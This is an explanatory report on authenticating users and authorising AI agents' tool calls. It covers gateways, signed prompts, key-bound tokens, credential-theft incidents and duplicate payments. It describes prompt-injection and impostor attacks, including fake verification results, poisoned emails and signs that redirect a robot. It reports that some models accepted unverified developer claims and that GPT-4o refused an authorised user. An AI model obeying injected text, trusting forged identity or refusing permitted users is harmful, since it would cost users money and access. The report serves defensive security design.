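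Models sometimes accept a test they wrote themselves as proof of who the user is. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told five models that the user was one of their developers, and all five declined to accept the claim alone. The researchers then asked each model to write a test that would identify a real developer. Claude refused. ChatGPT wrote questions but said that the answers could show only what the user knew. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote a test, marked the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although they had no outside evidence of the user's identity. Qwen and Mistral added that this gave the user no extra access. If an application saved such a verdict and granted permissions based on it, a harmless mistake would become a serious one.

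A model can also refuse an authorized user. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o had to reveal a fact to anyone who supplied the phrase "BlueMarineShores", but refused a user who supplied that exact phrase.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) compares models' own judgment with an outside check on payments. Uchibeke collected 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people tried to trick a simulated bank's agent, then replayed them on 14 models. The check, which Uchibeke's company makes, compares each transfer with a written policy. Where the policy allowed payments only to listed recipients, the models made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 trials without the check. With it, they made none in 69,297 trials, and payments still went through in 25,370 of those trials.

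The models' own failure rate was below 0.2%, and five of the 14 models made no forbidden transfers. But 112 of the 140 failures came from one trick, in which the attackers wrote a fake result from the tool that verifies recipients. Seven models then paid as though the verification had taken place. The outside check looked up the actual recipient and did not rely on the conversation, so the fake result did not affect it.

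A developer might verify the sender outside the model, tell the model the result and still let it decide. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models identically worded claims that were true in one version of a task and false in another. When a claim came with an authenticated identity and delegated authority, Claude and Nemotron acted on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and the increase for true claims was similar. In a later experiment, a label saying that the source's identity was verified had no effect on Claude or Llama and made Nemotron less willing to act. Verifying the source doesn't establish whether its claim is true, so a model given such a label still has to judge the claim itself.

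### One message through aiAuthZ

Sai Varun Kodathala's *aiAuthZ* checks the sender of each command outside the model, in a gateway that runs on a separate machine. The agent holds no credentials for that machine, so a manipulated agent cannot read the users' keys or rewrite its own permissions.

When Chris writes "Send the March invoice to the accountant," his software chooses a random nonce and uses the key he shares with the gateway to compute:

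tag = HMAC(*K*<sub>Chris</sub>, user ID, session ID, SHA-256(message), nonce, time)

SHA-256 is a common hash function. Both sides write the five fields in one fixed format, so that they compute the tag over identical bytes. The message then passes through these steps:

1. The gateway checks that the time is within the permitted window, which is 300 seconds by default.
2. It computes the tag again with its own copy of Chris's key and compares the two.
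3. It looks for the nonce in its store and records it, in one atomic step.
4. If the session is new, the gateway ties it to Chris. If the session already belongs to another user, it rejects the message.
5. It records the message as the session's active message, which expires after a set period.
6. The model reads the message and emits a tool call. The runtime sends the call to the gateway with the session ID and the ID of the active message.
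7. The gateway looks up whose message that was, applies that user's rules, and answers "allow" or "deny" before anything happens.

The session ID in the tag stops an attacker from moving Chris's message into a different conversation, perhaps one already full of hostile text. The order of the first three steps also matters, because if the gateway recorded the nonce before checking the tag, anyone who saw Chris's message in transit could send a junk message with the same nonce. The gateway would then reject the real message as a copy.

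The runtime's own credential identifies only the software. The runtime cannot set Chris as the active user, because the gateway determines the user from the last message it verified. A tool call fails without a recent verified message, so an agent that runs a scheduled job at night needs a separate identity. *aiAuthZ* allows designated system identities as well as human users.

Once Chris is authenticated as the sender, the gateway decides whether to authorise the tool call by applying three sets of rules in order. The first lists the roles that may use each tool, and by default nobody may use a tool that the policy does not mention. The second restricts the details of a call, such as which files it may open, which web addresses it may contact and who may receive a message. The third limits how often each tool may run. For the invoice, the gateway would check that an owner may send email,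 that the accountant is a permitted recipient, and that the agent has not exceeded its email limit.

These rules would have stopped the impostor who took over Ash by opening a private channel under the name "Chris". Without Chris's key, the impostor could sign only as himself. The gateway would tie the new channel to him and refuse him the owner's tools, even if the model accepted his messages as Chris's.

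### What the tests measured

Kodathala adapted eight attacks from *Agents of Chaos* and ran each five times on 15 models. A model counted as refusing an attack only if it did not make the dangerous tool call in any of the five runs. Among the fully tested models, refusal rates ranged from 100% for Anthropic's Fable 5 to 38% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, refused half. Qwen3 Max refused one of the four attacks it completed before its provider cut off the test. With only eight attacks, one more refusal raises a model's score by 12.5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

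Of the 116 combinations of model and attack, 44 led to a dangerous tool call, and the gateway blocked every one. This was almost guaranteed by the set-up, because Kodathala fixed the caller's role as a non-owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners. The test shows that the policy code works and that its decisions do not depend on the model, but it does not test whether the gateway can tell an owner from an impostor.

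Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, while the model calls took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds. The decision time covers only the policy engine. In a real deployment, the tool call must also travel to another machine and back, which usually takes longer than 0.03 milliseconds.

A second comparison measures how much identity checks add. Kodathala took the nine incidents from *Agents of Chaos* that concern authorisation or excessive use of resources, and compared the full design with a version that had only rules about tool calls and their details. The full design blocked all nine, and the reduced version blocked four. In the other five, the attacker posed as someone else and used a tool that the owner also needed, such as the command line. Rules that don't depend on who is calling must either permit or forbid that tool for everyone. A third version, which used delegation tokens with no rules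 about individual calls, blocked none, though such tokens are meant to work alongside a policy.

The version with four successes imitates the Open Agent Passport, the specification behind the check in *APort Vault*. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a median decision time of 53 milliseconds and no successful attacks in 879 attempts under a restrictive policy. That policy allowed no payments, so the result shows that the system enforces rules reliably, but not how well it separates good payments from bad ones. Kodathala rebuilt the logic of the rival designs and did not run their software, so the nine-to-four result is best taken as a measure of what identity adds to a set of rules.

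Strict rules also block useful work. Kodathala tested the gateway with Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public test suite for agents under attack. The gateway allowed payments only to known recipients. It blocked all seven tool calls that served the attacker, including two password changes. But the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack fell from 100% to 80% for both models, only because the gateway refused one legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The percentage is therefore evidently based on about five tasks and could be quite different in practice. Neither model had let an attack succeed without the gateway, so on this test the gateway reduced task completion with no measured reduction in successful attacks.

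### Hostile instructions under the owner's authority

The AgentDojo result came from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or other text that an agent will read. The agent read the hostile instructions while working for a genuine user, so identity played no part in the result.

Suppose Chris sends a properly signed request to summarise his inbox, and one email contains an instruction to forward last year's invoices to an outside address. If the model obeys, the tool call passes the sender checks because it carries the ID of Chris's latest message, the session belongs to Chris, and Chris is an owner. Only a rule about recipients can stop it. A tool call in which a dishonest router has changed the accountant's address would pass the same checks.

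The message ID ties a tool call to a person and a period of time, but not to what the person asked for. If Chris sends a second message while the agent is still working on the first, the runtime must attach the new ID to the agent's remaining calls for the first request, even though they have nothing to do with the second.

Leong tested which attacks still succeed after the cryptographic checks. The gate rejected old records and used nonces, as well as all 450 records with a wrong key, altered content or no tag. Leong then tested records with valid tags but hostile content, as might happen if a trusted program signed whatever it collected from the web. In 42 trials, the record contained a request to delete files in a folder that the agent had permission to clear, and the agent deleted files in 31 of those trials.

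Limiting the agent to one folder did contain the damage. The gate blocked all 83 attempts to delete something outside that folder. In 34 of these, the path went through a link inside the permitted folder that led out of it. Checking only the text of the path would have allowed all 34, so the gate has to work out where a path leads.

A narrower grant, such as a signed mission in AuthGuard-R, reduces what an injected instruction can make the agent do. A robot ordered to take medicine to Station 101 may pass a printed notice saying the station is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The language model may change its plan, but the gate takes the destination only from the signed mission. Chepuri and Srivastava ran 240 similar attacks on two models. The models followed the attacker in 109 trials, and the gate blocked all 109 resulting actions.

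This precision takes work because, for every task, someone must turn the request into a structured mission and the operator must read it before signing. Chepuri and Srivastava also point out that a signature does not make a mission safe or well written. If Station 101 really is closed, as stated in the notice, the robot needs a new signed mission before it can deliver the medicine anywhere else.

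### Bypassed gateways and stolen keys

A gateway can stop only the tool calls that reach it. Kodathala connected a gateway to two agent runtimes but left on their built-in tools for files, web access and the command line. The models used the built-in tools for the sensitive action and never called the gateway.

*aiAuthZ* includes three remedies, all of which the operator must set up. A checking program warns the operator if built-in tools duplicate those behind the gateway. A stricter installation puts the agent on a network whose only way out is the gateway. The third and strongest remedy keeps passwords and other secrets on the gateway, which adds them only to calls it has approved, so an agent that bypasses the gateway has no credential for Chris's mailbox. That agent could still damage files on its own machine, so the second and third remedies work best together.

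If someone steals Chris's key, the gateway will treat the thief's messages as Chris's. The rules on recipients and frequency still apply, but they limit the thief no more than they limit Chris. The gateway also stores a copy of every user's key, so someone who takes over the gateway can send commands as any user.

One defence is to require more than one person's signature. Zhu and colleagues describe a check that accepts an approval only if it is recent, matches the exact action, and carries signatures from a sufficient group of people. For an action *x*, let 𝒬<sub>*x*</sub> be the collection of groups that may approve it. The smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise is:

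κ(*x*) = min { |*Q*| : *Q* ∈ 𝒬<sub>*x*</sub> }

If any two of three managers can approve a payment, κ = 2, so one stolen key is not enough. The formula assumes that the keys are independent, but if two managers keep their keys on the same laptop, a thief can get both at once.

In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Nemotron and Llama requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials in which the approval was invalid. The check at the tool blocked all of these requests. It could not catch a false claim that had enough valid signatures, because it could not independently verify the claim. When only one signer was required, compromising that signer raised the rate at which Claude requested the action on false claims from 0% to 40%.

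Shared keys also make it hard to prove that Chris sent an order if Chris later denies it, because the gateway's operator could have made the tag. *aiAuthZ* also issues a receipt for each accepted message, a QR code with its own HMAC tag. The codes could still be verified in 94% of tests with compression, resizing, screenshots and cropping, but they too rely on a shared key.

Kodathala acknowledges this limit and recommends digital signatures where an outsider must be able to settle a dispute. The gateway would then hold only Chris's public key, so its operator could not sign for him. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) addresses this limit and another in *aiAuthZ*, which gave people no way to approve one particular action.

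### What other schemes sign

Several proposals attach cryptographic proof to some part of an agent's work, and they differ mainly in what the proof covers.

| Scheme | Key used | What the proof covers | What a valid proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | User's key, shared with the gateway | One message from a user | Whether the tool call does what the message asked |
| Authenticated prompts | Agent's private key | Each instruction, its origin and its limits | Whether a person wrote the first instruction |
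| AttestMCP | Key for one connection | One tool call | Whether a person asked for it |
| AuthGuard-R | Operator's private key | A whole mission | Whether the mission is safe |
| Mutual TLS | Each program's private key | A connection between two programs | Who wrote what passes through it |

Authenticated prompts address the long chains of instructions that agents create for themselves. Asked to analyse quarterly sales, an agent may tell itself to search a report for revenue, and then to extract figures from a spreadsheet. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, give every such instruction a signature, a link to the instruction it came from, a copy of the original request and a policy. The policy contains a set *A* of allowed resources and a set *D* of denied ones. A new instruction inherits both:

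*A*<sub>child</sub> = *A*<sub>parent</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>tool</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>organisation</sub>

*D*<sub>child</sub> = *D*<sub>parent</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>tool</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>organisation</sub>

An intersection is never larger than any of its input sets, so each step can only keep or reduce what the agent may reach. If the original request excludes access to credentials, no later instruction can restore it, however many steps an attacker uses. *aiAuthZ* does not narrow access in this way, because it applies the same rules to every call that follows Chris's message.

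The inherited policy gives more protection here than the signature. A hostile document can lead the agent to write a harmful instruction, which the agent will sign like any other, but the policy's ban on the resource prevents the harm. The agent also signs the first instruction, using permissions from the user's login, so the scheme relies on another system to establish that Chris was there. *aiAuthZ* provides that evidence, and the two methods could reasonably be used together.

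To catch misuse of permitted resources, Rajagopalan and Rao suggest using a language model to score how far an instruction has drifted from the original request. They treat the score as advisory because it again relies on a model's judgment of text. They report detecting every attack in six categories with no false alarms, but they describe only one representative attack per category and withhold the full evaluation. The guarantee that permissions never grow depends on the set arithmetic, not on those results. Rajagopalan and Rao consider policy writing the biggest remaining limitation, because the system will enforce a policy even if it is a bad one.

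AttestMCP, which *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes, protects the tool call itself:

tag = HMAC(*K*<sub>session</sub>, session ID, tool ID, hash of the arguments)

The tag exposes later changes to the call, but a call prompted by an injected email would still carry a valid tag. AttestMCP therefore adds a table of permitted tools and arguments. The system fixes this table before the agent reads any untrusted material, and the agent cannot extend it.

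*Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*, guidance from the American research organisation RAND, suits organisations that want existing products. It recommends JSON Web Tokens, which are signed statements about a user or program, and a gateway as the single entry point for clients. It also recommends mutual TLS, in which the programs at both ends of an encrypted connection prove their identity. These measures keep strangers from connecting to a tool, and they are easier to buy and maintain than a research prototype.

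RAND's guidance does not describe how to sign each user's message or give it a nonce. Mutual TLS would not have exposed the routers that altered agents' traffic, because a router is a legitimate endpoint of both its connections.

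## Making stolen credentials useless on another machine

Stolen credentials get past a gateway's checks. Many agents use bearer tokens or API keys (long-lived passwords for programs), which work from any computer. One remedy is to tie each credential to a private key that never leaves Chris's machine, so a copied credential doesn't work elsewhere.

### How thieves collect agents' credentials

In August 2025, attackers released malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. Installing them ran a hidden program that searched the developer's computer for GitHub tokens, keys for publishing software packages, server login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The program then posted what it found in public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian (2025), a company that looks for leaked credentials, found 2,349 different credentials in 1,079 of these repositories, and it counts each repository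 as one compromised machine. About half of the credentials still worked at the time.

The next day, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, probably without accessing the developers' machines again. GitGuardian found another 82,901 credentials in those repositories, of which 11,168 were valid.

The program also asked AI coding tools on the infected machines to search for secrets. On 366 machines where it tried this, the tools wrote the requested list of files only 95 times, and GitGuardian's analysis suggests that many of them refused. But as Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* explains, the program collected GitHub tokens and environment variables directly, so the tools' refusals did not protect that data.

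Software keeps agents' credentials where they are easy to find. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (April 2025) reported that the Claude Desktop app kept its settings on a Mac in a file that every user and program on the machine could read. That file could contain API keys in plain text. The coding tools Cursor and Windsurf stored chat logs with the same permissions, and users sometimes type credentials into a chat. Trail of Bits recommends using the operating system's encrypted credential store.

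The settings file held keys for Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer agents outside tools and data through a standard from Anthropic. For *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and had an AI model classify their README files to find out what credentials these servers need. About 88% of servers required credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password.

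These figures are rough. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, and the model read descriptions instead of code and labeled 26.4% of servers "unknown". Skverer's company also sells a remedy. Still, even if every unknown server used OAuth, OAuth's share would be about 35%, well below the share with static keys.

OAuth tokens can be stolen too. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores business records. Salesloft said the attackers got into its GitHub account between March and June, then took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that customers probably saw Drift as just another approved app, although connecting it made the safety of their Salesforce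 data depend on Salesloft's cloud.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers exported data from at least 8 to 18 August and searched it for passwords and cloud keys that might open further systems. Eighteen of the internet addresses linked to the campaign are exits from Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

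### Tying a token to a key

A key-bound token works only with proof that the sender holds a particular private key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a way to add this proof to OAuth, which is now an internet standard, RFC 9449. Suppose Chris's agent needs access to his accounting service:

1. The agent's software creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
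2. It asks the authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, for an access token. It signs a proof with the private key and sends this with the request.
3. The authorisation server checks the proof and issues a token linked to the public key, usually by putting a hash of that key in the token.
4. The software sends the token to the accounting service, along with a new proof for each request.

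The proof includes the public key and a signature over these items:

proof = Sign(private key; method, address, time, identifier, SHA-256(token), nonce)

The method is the type of web request, such as GET for reading data or POST for submitting it. The identifier is different for every proof, and 96 random bits are enough to make it so. The nonce is optional and comes from the server. The accounting service accepts the request only if:

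- the signature is valid for the public key in the proof
- the method and address match the request
- the time is recent, and the nonce is current if the service has supplied one
- the token hash in the proof matches the token that arrived
- the public key in the proof matches the key hash linked to the token.

If Dana steals the token, she can create her own key pair and sign a valid proof, but the hash of her public key will not match the one in the token. If she changes the hash in the token, she invalidates the authorisation server's signature on it.

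The token hash stops an attacker from using a proof made for one token with another. Chris's software might hold two tokens tied to the same key, one for his personal account and one for his company's. Without the hash, an attacker could take a proof made for the personal token and use it with the company token.

Dana could still capture a token with its proof and resend both to the same address. To stop her, the service has to store each proof's identifier until the proof expires, as the bank did with nonces. Fett and colleagues make this step optional because it is difficult when several servers answer at one address without sharing their records. A service that skips it accepts copies until the proof is too old, and they suggest setting that limit at seconds or minutes.

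The server's nonce is somewhat misnamed, because software may reuse it until the server supplies another. It limits how far ahead anyone can prepare proofs. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs proofs with future dates on a bank computer, then copies them to another machine to avoid the bank's audit controls. Malicious code on Chris's laptop could do the same. An unpredictable nonce that the server changes regularly prevents both attacks.

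Without such a nonce, the token hash still limits the damage. An attacker with prepared proofs can use the current access token until it expires. They might also have prepared proofs for the refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the software exchanges for new access tokens. But a new access token would be useless to them, because they could not have signed its hash before it existed. Fett and colleagues therefore recommend short-lived access tokens where servers don't use nonces.

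### What the proof does not cover

The signature in a DPoP proof covers a request's method and its address up to the question mark. It leaves out search terms and other details after the question mark, the body, and nearly all the headers. Suppose Chris's agent submits an order to pay Dana 500 dollars. The amount and recipient are in the body, so anyone able to change the body could turn 500 dollars into 5,000 without invalidating the proof.

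The encrypted connection normally prevents such changes in transit, but not if a program in the middle decrypts the traffic, as some companies' security proxies do. If such a proxy sent only the altered order, a bank that tracked identifiers would still accept it, because the identifier would be new.

Fett and colleagues deliberately left these parts out because two programs can write the same web request in slightly different forms, which makes it hard for both ends to compute a signature over exactly the same bytes. Developers may add further items to the proof.

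HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421) lets the sender choose which parts of a request to sign. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) notes that the signature stays valid only if any changes are limited to the unsigned parts. If the signed parts include a hash of the body, the bank can recompute the hash from the body it received and detect an altered amount. A signature over only the method and address would leave the body unprotected, as DPoP does.

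Guan's own proposal covers the body of requests to AI models. It starts with a hash of this form:

commitment = SHA-256(label, choice of fields, selected parts of the request, nonce)

Both sides first put the request into a standard format, as in *aiAuthZ*. The hash can cover the whole request or only fields the sender lists. If the sender lists fields, the hash also records which of them were absent, so nobody can add one later without being detected.

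The model's provider then signs the commitment together with a hash of its answer. If a router rewrote a tool call, the agent's software could detect that the answer no longer matched the signed hash. The software must know which key belongs to the provider, since a dishonest router could sign its own version. Guan has built a prototype and tested it in local simulations.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

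The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, so MCP's rules on credentials affect many agents.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. Developers who support it for servers reached over the web should follow a version of OAuth, and the agent's software must send its token as a bearer token with every request. When the software requests a token, it must name the MCP server it intends to use the token with. That server must reject tokens issued for any other server and must not pass the token on to another service.

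This check stops a dishonest MCP server from using Chris's token somewhere else, but it does not stop a thief from using the token at the server it was issued for, because the thief's request looks the same as Chris's.

To guard against token theft, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires secure storage and recommends short-lived access tokens. When software that cannot keep a secret uses a refresh token, the authorisation server must replace it with a new one. These measures shorten the time a thief has but do not tie a token to a machine. An MCP server that runs on the user's own computer should take its credentials from its environment, which could expose them to malware like the Nx program, which collected environment variables.

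*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six changes to authorisation in that version of MCP. Most help software find the right authorisation server and avoid mixing up credentials from different servers, and none introduces key-bound tokens.

That may change. Early in 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol listed a DPoP proposal among ideas they would review when they had time. By August, their roadmap included finishing the DPoP specification and promoting its use. They acknowledged that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens.

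### A separate hardware key for each service

DPoP does not specify where the private key must be stored. If Chris's software keeps it in a file next to the token, a program like the one in the Nx attack can copy both. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes keeping agents' keys in secure hardware, such as the security chip in a laptop, which can sign with a key but will not export it.

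The design is modelled on passkeys, the hardware-held keys that people use to log in to websites. A passkey requires a person to act each time, so an agent working alone cannot use one. Ganesan instead uses a background program called the authenticator, which runs separately from the agent and is the only program that can ask the hardware to sign. The design treats the model and every program it starts as untrusted.

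Before Chris's agent can use a service, the authenticator registers a key:

1. The runtime asks the service to register the agent. The service replies with a nonce.
2. The authenticator creates a key pair in the secure hardware for this service alone.
3. It produces an attestation, which is signed evidence about the machine and how it protects the key. The attestation includes the nonce.
4. Chris approves a list of permitted actions, called a mandate, with his own passkey.
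5. The service checks the attestation and the approval, then stores the public key under Chris's account.

The nonce ensures that the attestation is new. Without it, an attacker could present one the machine produced months earlier, before someone tampered with its software.

Manufacturers use different attestation formats, so Ganesan sorts machines into four levels that any service can use in its rules. For example, a package registry could require at least level 2 and a person's approval before an agent publishes anything.

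| Level | Where the key is | What this means for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | In protected hardware that also isolates the agent's code | Neither the key nor the agent's code is exposed to the rest of the machine |
| 2 | In a security chip | Malicious software can't copy the key but may try to use it |
| 1 | In the operating system's key store, without separate hardware | Software that breaks into the key store may copy the key |
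| 0 | In ordinary software | Software that can read the key can copy it |

After registration, an action goes through these steps:

1. The model asks to perform an action at the service.
2. The runtime takes the service's address from the live encrypted connection. The model cannot supply or change it.
3. The service sends a fresh challenge.
4. The authenticator checks that the mandate permits the action and is still in force.
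5. The hardware signs the service's name and address, the challenge, a hash of the mandate, the machine's level, a counter and the action.
6. The service checks the signature and each signed item. It then issues a short-lived token that DPoP ties to the agent's key.

The address protects Chris if a hostile web page persuades the model to log in to a fake version of his bank. The authenticator has no key for the fake address, so it cannot log in there. If the agent did have a key for the fake site, perhaps because Chris registered it by mistake, the site's owner could request a challenge from the real bank and pass it to the agent. The bank would reject the agent's signature because it would contain the fake address and come from a key not registered with the bank.

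The challenge stops anyone from replaying an old signature, and the counter helps the service detect a copied key. If a thief copied the key when the counter was at 50, the thief and the genuine agent would both sign their next request with number 51. The service would revoke the key when it received the same number twice, but it would already have accepted the first request. Genuine requests that arrive out of order could also cause the service to revoke the key.

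For an agent in the cloud, the hardware releases keys only if the software's measurement matches the expected one, and each key lasts for one task. If Chris moves a task from his laptop to the cloud, the laptop's key stays on the laptop, and the cloud agent receives a new key with a mandate no wider than the original.

Nobody has yet built the complete system. Ganesan reports no measurements of speed or ease of use, and the security analysis is an informal argument that still needs formal proof. Ganesan, who designed the system, compares it with five real incidents and judges that it would have blocked three, including the Nx attack, and limited the damage in the other two.

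### Malicious code on the right machine

Secure hardware keeps a thief from copying a key, but malicious code on Chris's laptop can still use the key to sign. Fett and colleagues warn that anyone who can run code inside the client software can create valid DPoP proofs for as long as the client is online. The attacker can use those proofs from the victim's machine or send them to another one.

The attacker might also avoid the protected key. Malicious code inside the client can quietly request a new authorisation and tie the resulting tokens to a key the attacker controls. Those tokens then work on the attacker's machine, even when Chris's is off. Ganesan's design would make this harder, because a new key is useless until a person approves its mandate with a passkey.

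The authenticator also refuses to sign for programs it did not start, directly or through another program. Most desktop operating systems offer no secure way to prove which program made a request, so Ganesan describes this as a software check that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat. If the agent installs a malicious package, the package runs as one of the agent's own programs, and a check based on which program started which might let it through. The package would still be limited to the actions in the mandate, and it could not forge a person's approval.

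In the Nx attack, key-bound credentials would have made the posted tokens useless to the attackers and anyone else who downloaded them. The hidden program could still have tried to make private repositories public, but only while it was running on a developer's machine, not a day later as the attackers did. A mandate that did not allow an agent to change a repository's visibility would have stopped any attempt made through the agent's key.

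The benefit in the Drift case is less certain. If Salesloft had kept private keys in separate hardware, the stolen tokens alone would not have worked from Tor. But the attackers had already reached Drift's cloud environment, and if that access let them request signatures, they could have continued until Salesloft shut them out.

Tying a key to a machine does not stop prompt injection, because the misled agent sends its request from the right machine with a valid signature.

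### Services that accept only bearer tokens

A key-bound token protects Chris only at services that check for the key. Fett and colleagues expect that an older service without DPoP support would probably accept such a token as an ordinary bearer token, because the usual token format requires software to ignore fields it does not recognise. Dana could then use a stolen token there without proof of having the key. A service that supports both key-bound and bearer tokens must reject a key-bound token presented as a bearer token, or an attacker could avoid the check by leaving out the proof.

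An organisation can gain some protection before it updates every service. Its authorisation server can tie only the refresh token to a key and keep issuing ordinary access tokens. A thief who steals both tokens can use the access token until it expires but cannot get a new one without the private key. This is a sensible first step because only the authorisation server and the agent's software need to change.

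For services that support none of these methods, Ganesan suggests a broker, a program that obtains the old kind of token and uses it without showing it to the model, so nobody can talk the agent into revealing it. This resembles the strongest setting in *aiAuthZ*, in which the gateway holds the passwords. A token stolen from the broker or the service's logs still works anywhere, so Ganesan's design gives actions that use these tokens a level no higher than 1.

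Old keys are likely to remain in use for some time. Ganesan cites a 2026 survey of public GitHub repositories that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid. The owner of an exposed key has to revoke it, but GitGuardian found that developers often only delete the file that revealed the key, so every copy still works.

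## When an agent repeats an authorised action under a new token

Suppose Chris confirms one transfer of 500 dollars to Dana. A program called the issuer gives his agent a single-use token for the transfer, and the bank accepts the token and pays. The connection drops before the bank's reply arrives, so the agent can't tell whether the payment went through and asks the issuer for permission again. The issuer's records show that the first token has been used, but they don't link that token to the confirmation behind the new request. The issuer therefore issues a second token, which the bank accepts as new, and Dana receives another 500 dollars.

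*Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, the source of this example, introduces the term semantic replay for repeating an authorised action more times than the authorisation allows, with a new token each time. This can happen without an attacker. An ordinary nonce check would reject a reused token, but the second payment uses a new, valid one. It also comes from the right agent on the right machine, so the checks described so far accept it.

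### How often agents ask again

That paper reports tests of agents from three model families on 282 high-risk actions, such as payments, messages and changes to credentials. Each model family faced every action with four kinds of uncertain outcome, three times each, for a total of 10,152 runs. In 4,036 runs (39.8%), the agent requested an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. The rate for each model family was between 36% and 44%.

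Retrying a payment that timed out can be correct, because the payment may never have happened, but a careful agent would check the account first. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents in a sandbox of six simulated services, most of which let them look up earlier actions. Li also told the agents that every action should happen exactly once. After a lost confirmation, six leading models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, and two weaker models did so in 18%.

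These figures are compatible with the 58%, which counts requests, not completed duplicates. An issuer should expect frequent repeat requests, even from an agent that would rarely pay twice if it could check. When Li removed the reminder to act exactly once, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a lookup could have resolved, mostly because of the weaker models.

### Agents that forget they have acted

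Many agent programs save checkpoints, so that an agent can return to an earlier point after a crash. This restores the agent's memory but does not undo a payment. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe how a dishonest payee could exploit the difference. Suppose Dana runs a service that Chris's agent uses to confirm receipts:

1. The agent invents a reference number and transfers 500 dollars to Dana.
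2. It contacts Dana's service, which sends back a malformed reply that crashes it.
3. The runtime restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer.
4. The agent makes the transfer again, with a new reference number.

The bank in this example recognises repeats by their reference number, which would work with a conventional program that sends the same request after a crash. A language model writes the request again from scratch and may choose a different number, in which case the bank would pay again. Dana could repeat the trick for another 500 dollars each time. In tests with the coding tool Claude Code, the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank, all ten restored runs paid twice, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The test was small and covered only one model.

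A restored agent can also regain an approval that it has already used. In another scenario, an employee gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, lets the agent delete it, and then restores the agent to its state just after the approval. The employee can then direct the agent to delete a different customer's data. A server that checked only the approval's signature accepted the approval in both attempts, while a server that kept a list of used approvals rejected the reused one.

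Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated tool calls or related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. They propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent and using a small language model to check whether a new call repeats a logged one. They have not built this system, and the small model could misclassify a call or be manipulated by an attacker.

### What counts as one authorisation

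To count uses correctly, the issuer needs to identify the authorisation by something that stays the same when the token changes. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* defines it in two steps:

action = (person, operation, arguments, resource)

authorisation = (action, confirmation, *b*)

Here *b* is the permitted number of uses, which is 1 for Chris's transfer. The confirmation records one decision by Chris, and the next section explains how to obtain this record. Without it, the issuer could not distinguish a repeated request from a second payment that Chris wants. To pay Dana twice, Chris has to confirm each payment separately.

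The definition leaves out the token, the session and the program that makes the payment, so changing any of them gives the agent no extra uses. But the confirmation must keep the same identifier if Chris's screen reloads or his device resends his answer. Otherwise, the issuer would count one decision as two.

The issuer must also recognise the same action when the agent words it differently. For example, "500" and "500.00" are the same amount, but a transfer to another of Dana's accounts may need a separate decision. The researchers tested this on 27 high-risk tools, with 324 pairs of calls that had the same effect and 324 pairs that did not. Rules written for each tool reduced the number of missed equivalents from 45 pairs (13.9%) to 3 (0.9%) and never treated two different actions as the same. However, someone has to write and maintain these rules, and the system rejects a call if they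 leave its meaning unclear.

### Issued, prepared and committed

CapLease, the system that the paper proposes, keeps a permanent ledger with one record for each authorisation. The record has *b* slots, one for each permitted use. For Chris's transfer, the single slot goes through three states:

1. A separate program checks that the agent may make this transfer. CapLease then looks for a record with the same action and confirmation. If there is none, it creates one and marks the slot "issued". If there is one, it returns that record.
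2. The program that will make the payment asks to use the slot. In one atomic step, CapLease changes the slot from "issued" to "prepared" and calculates a key *k*.
3. The program sends the payment to the bank together with *k*.
4. The bank returns a receipt containing *k*. CapLease checks the receipt and marks the slot "committed".

The key is a hash of three items that stay the same for a given slot:

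*k* = H(record number, slot number, tool)

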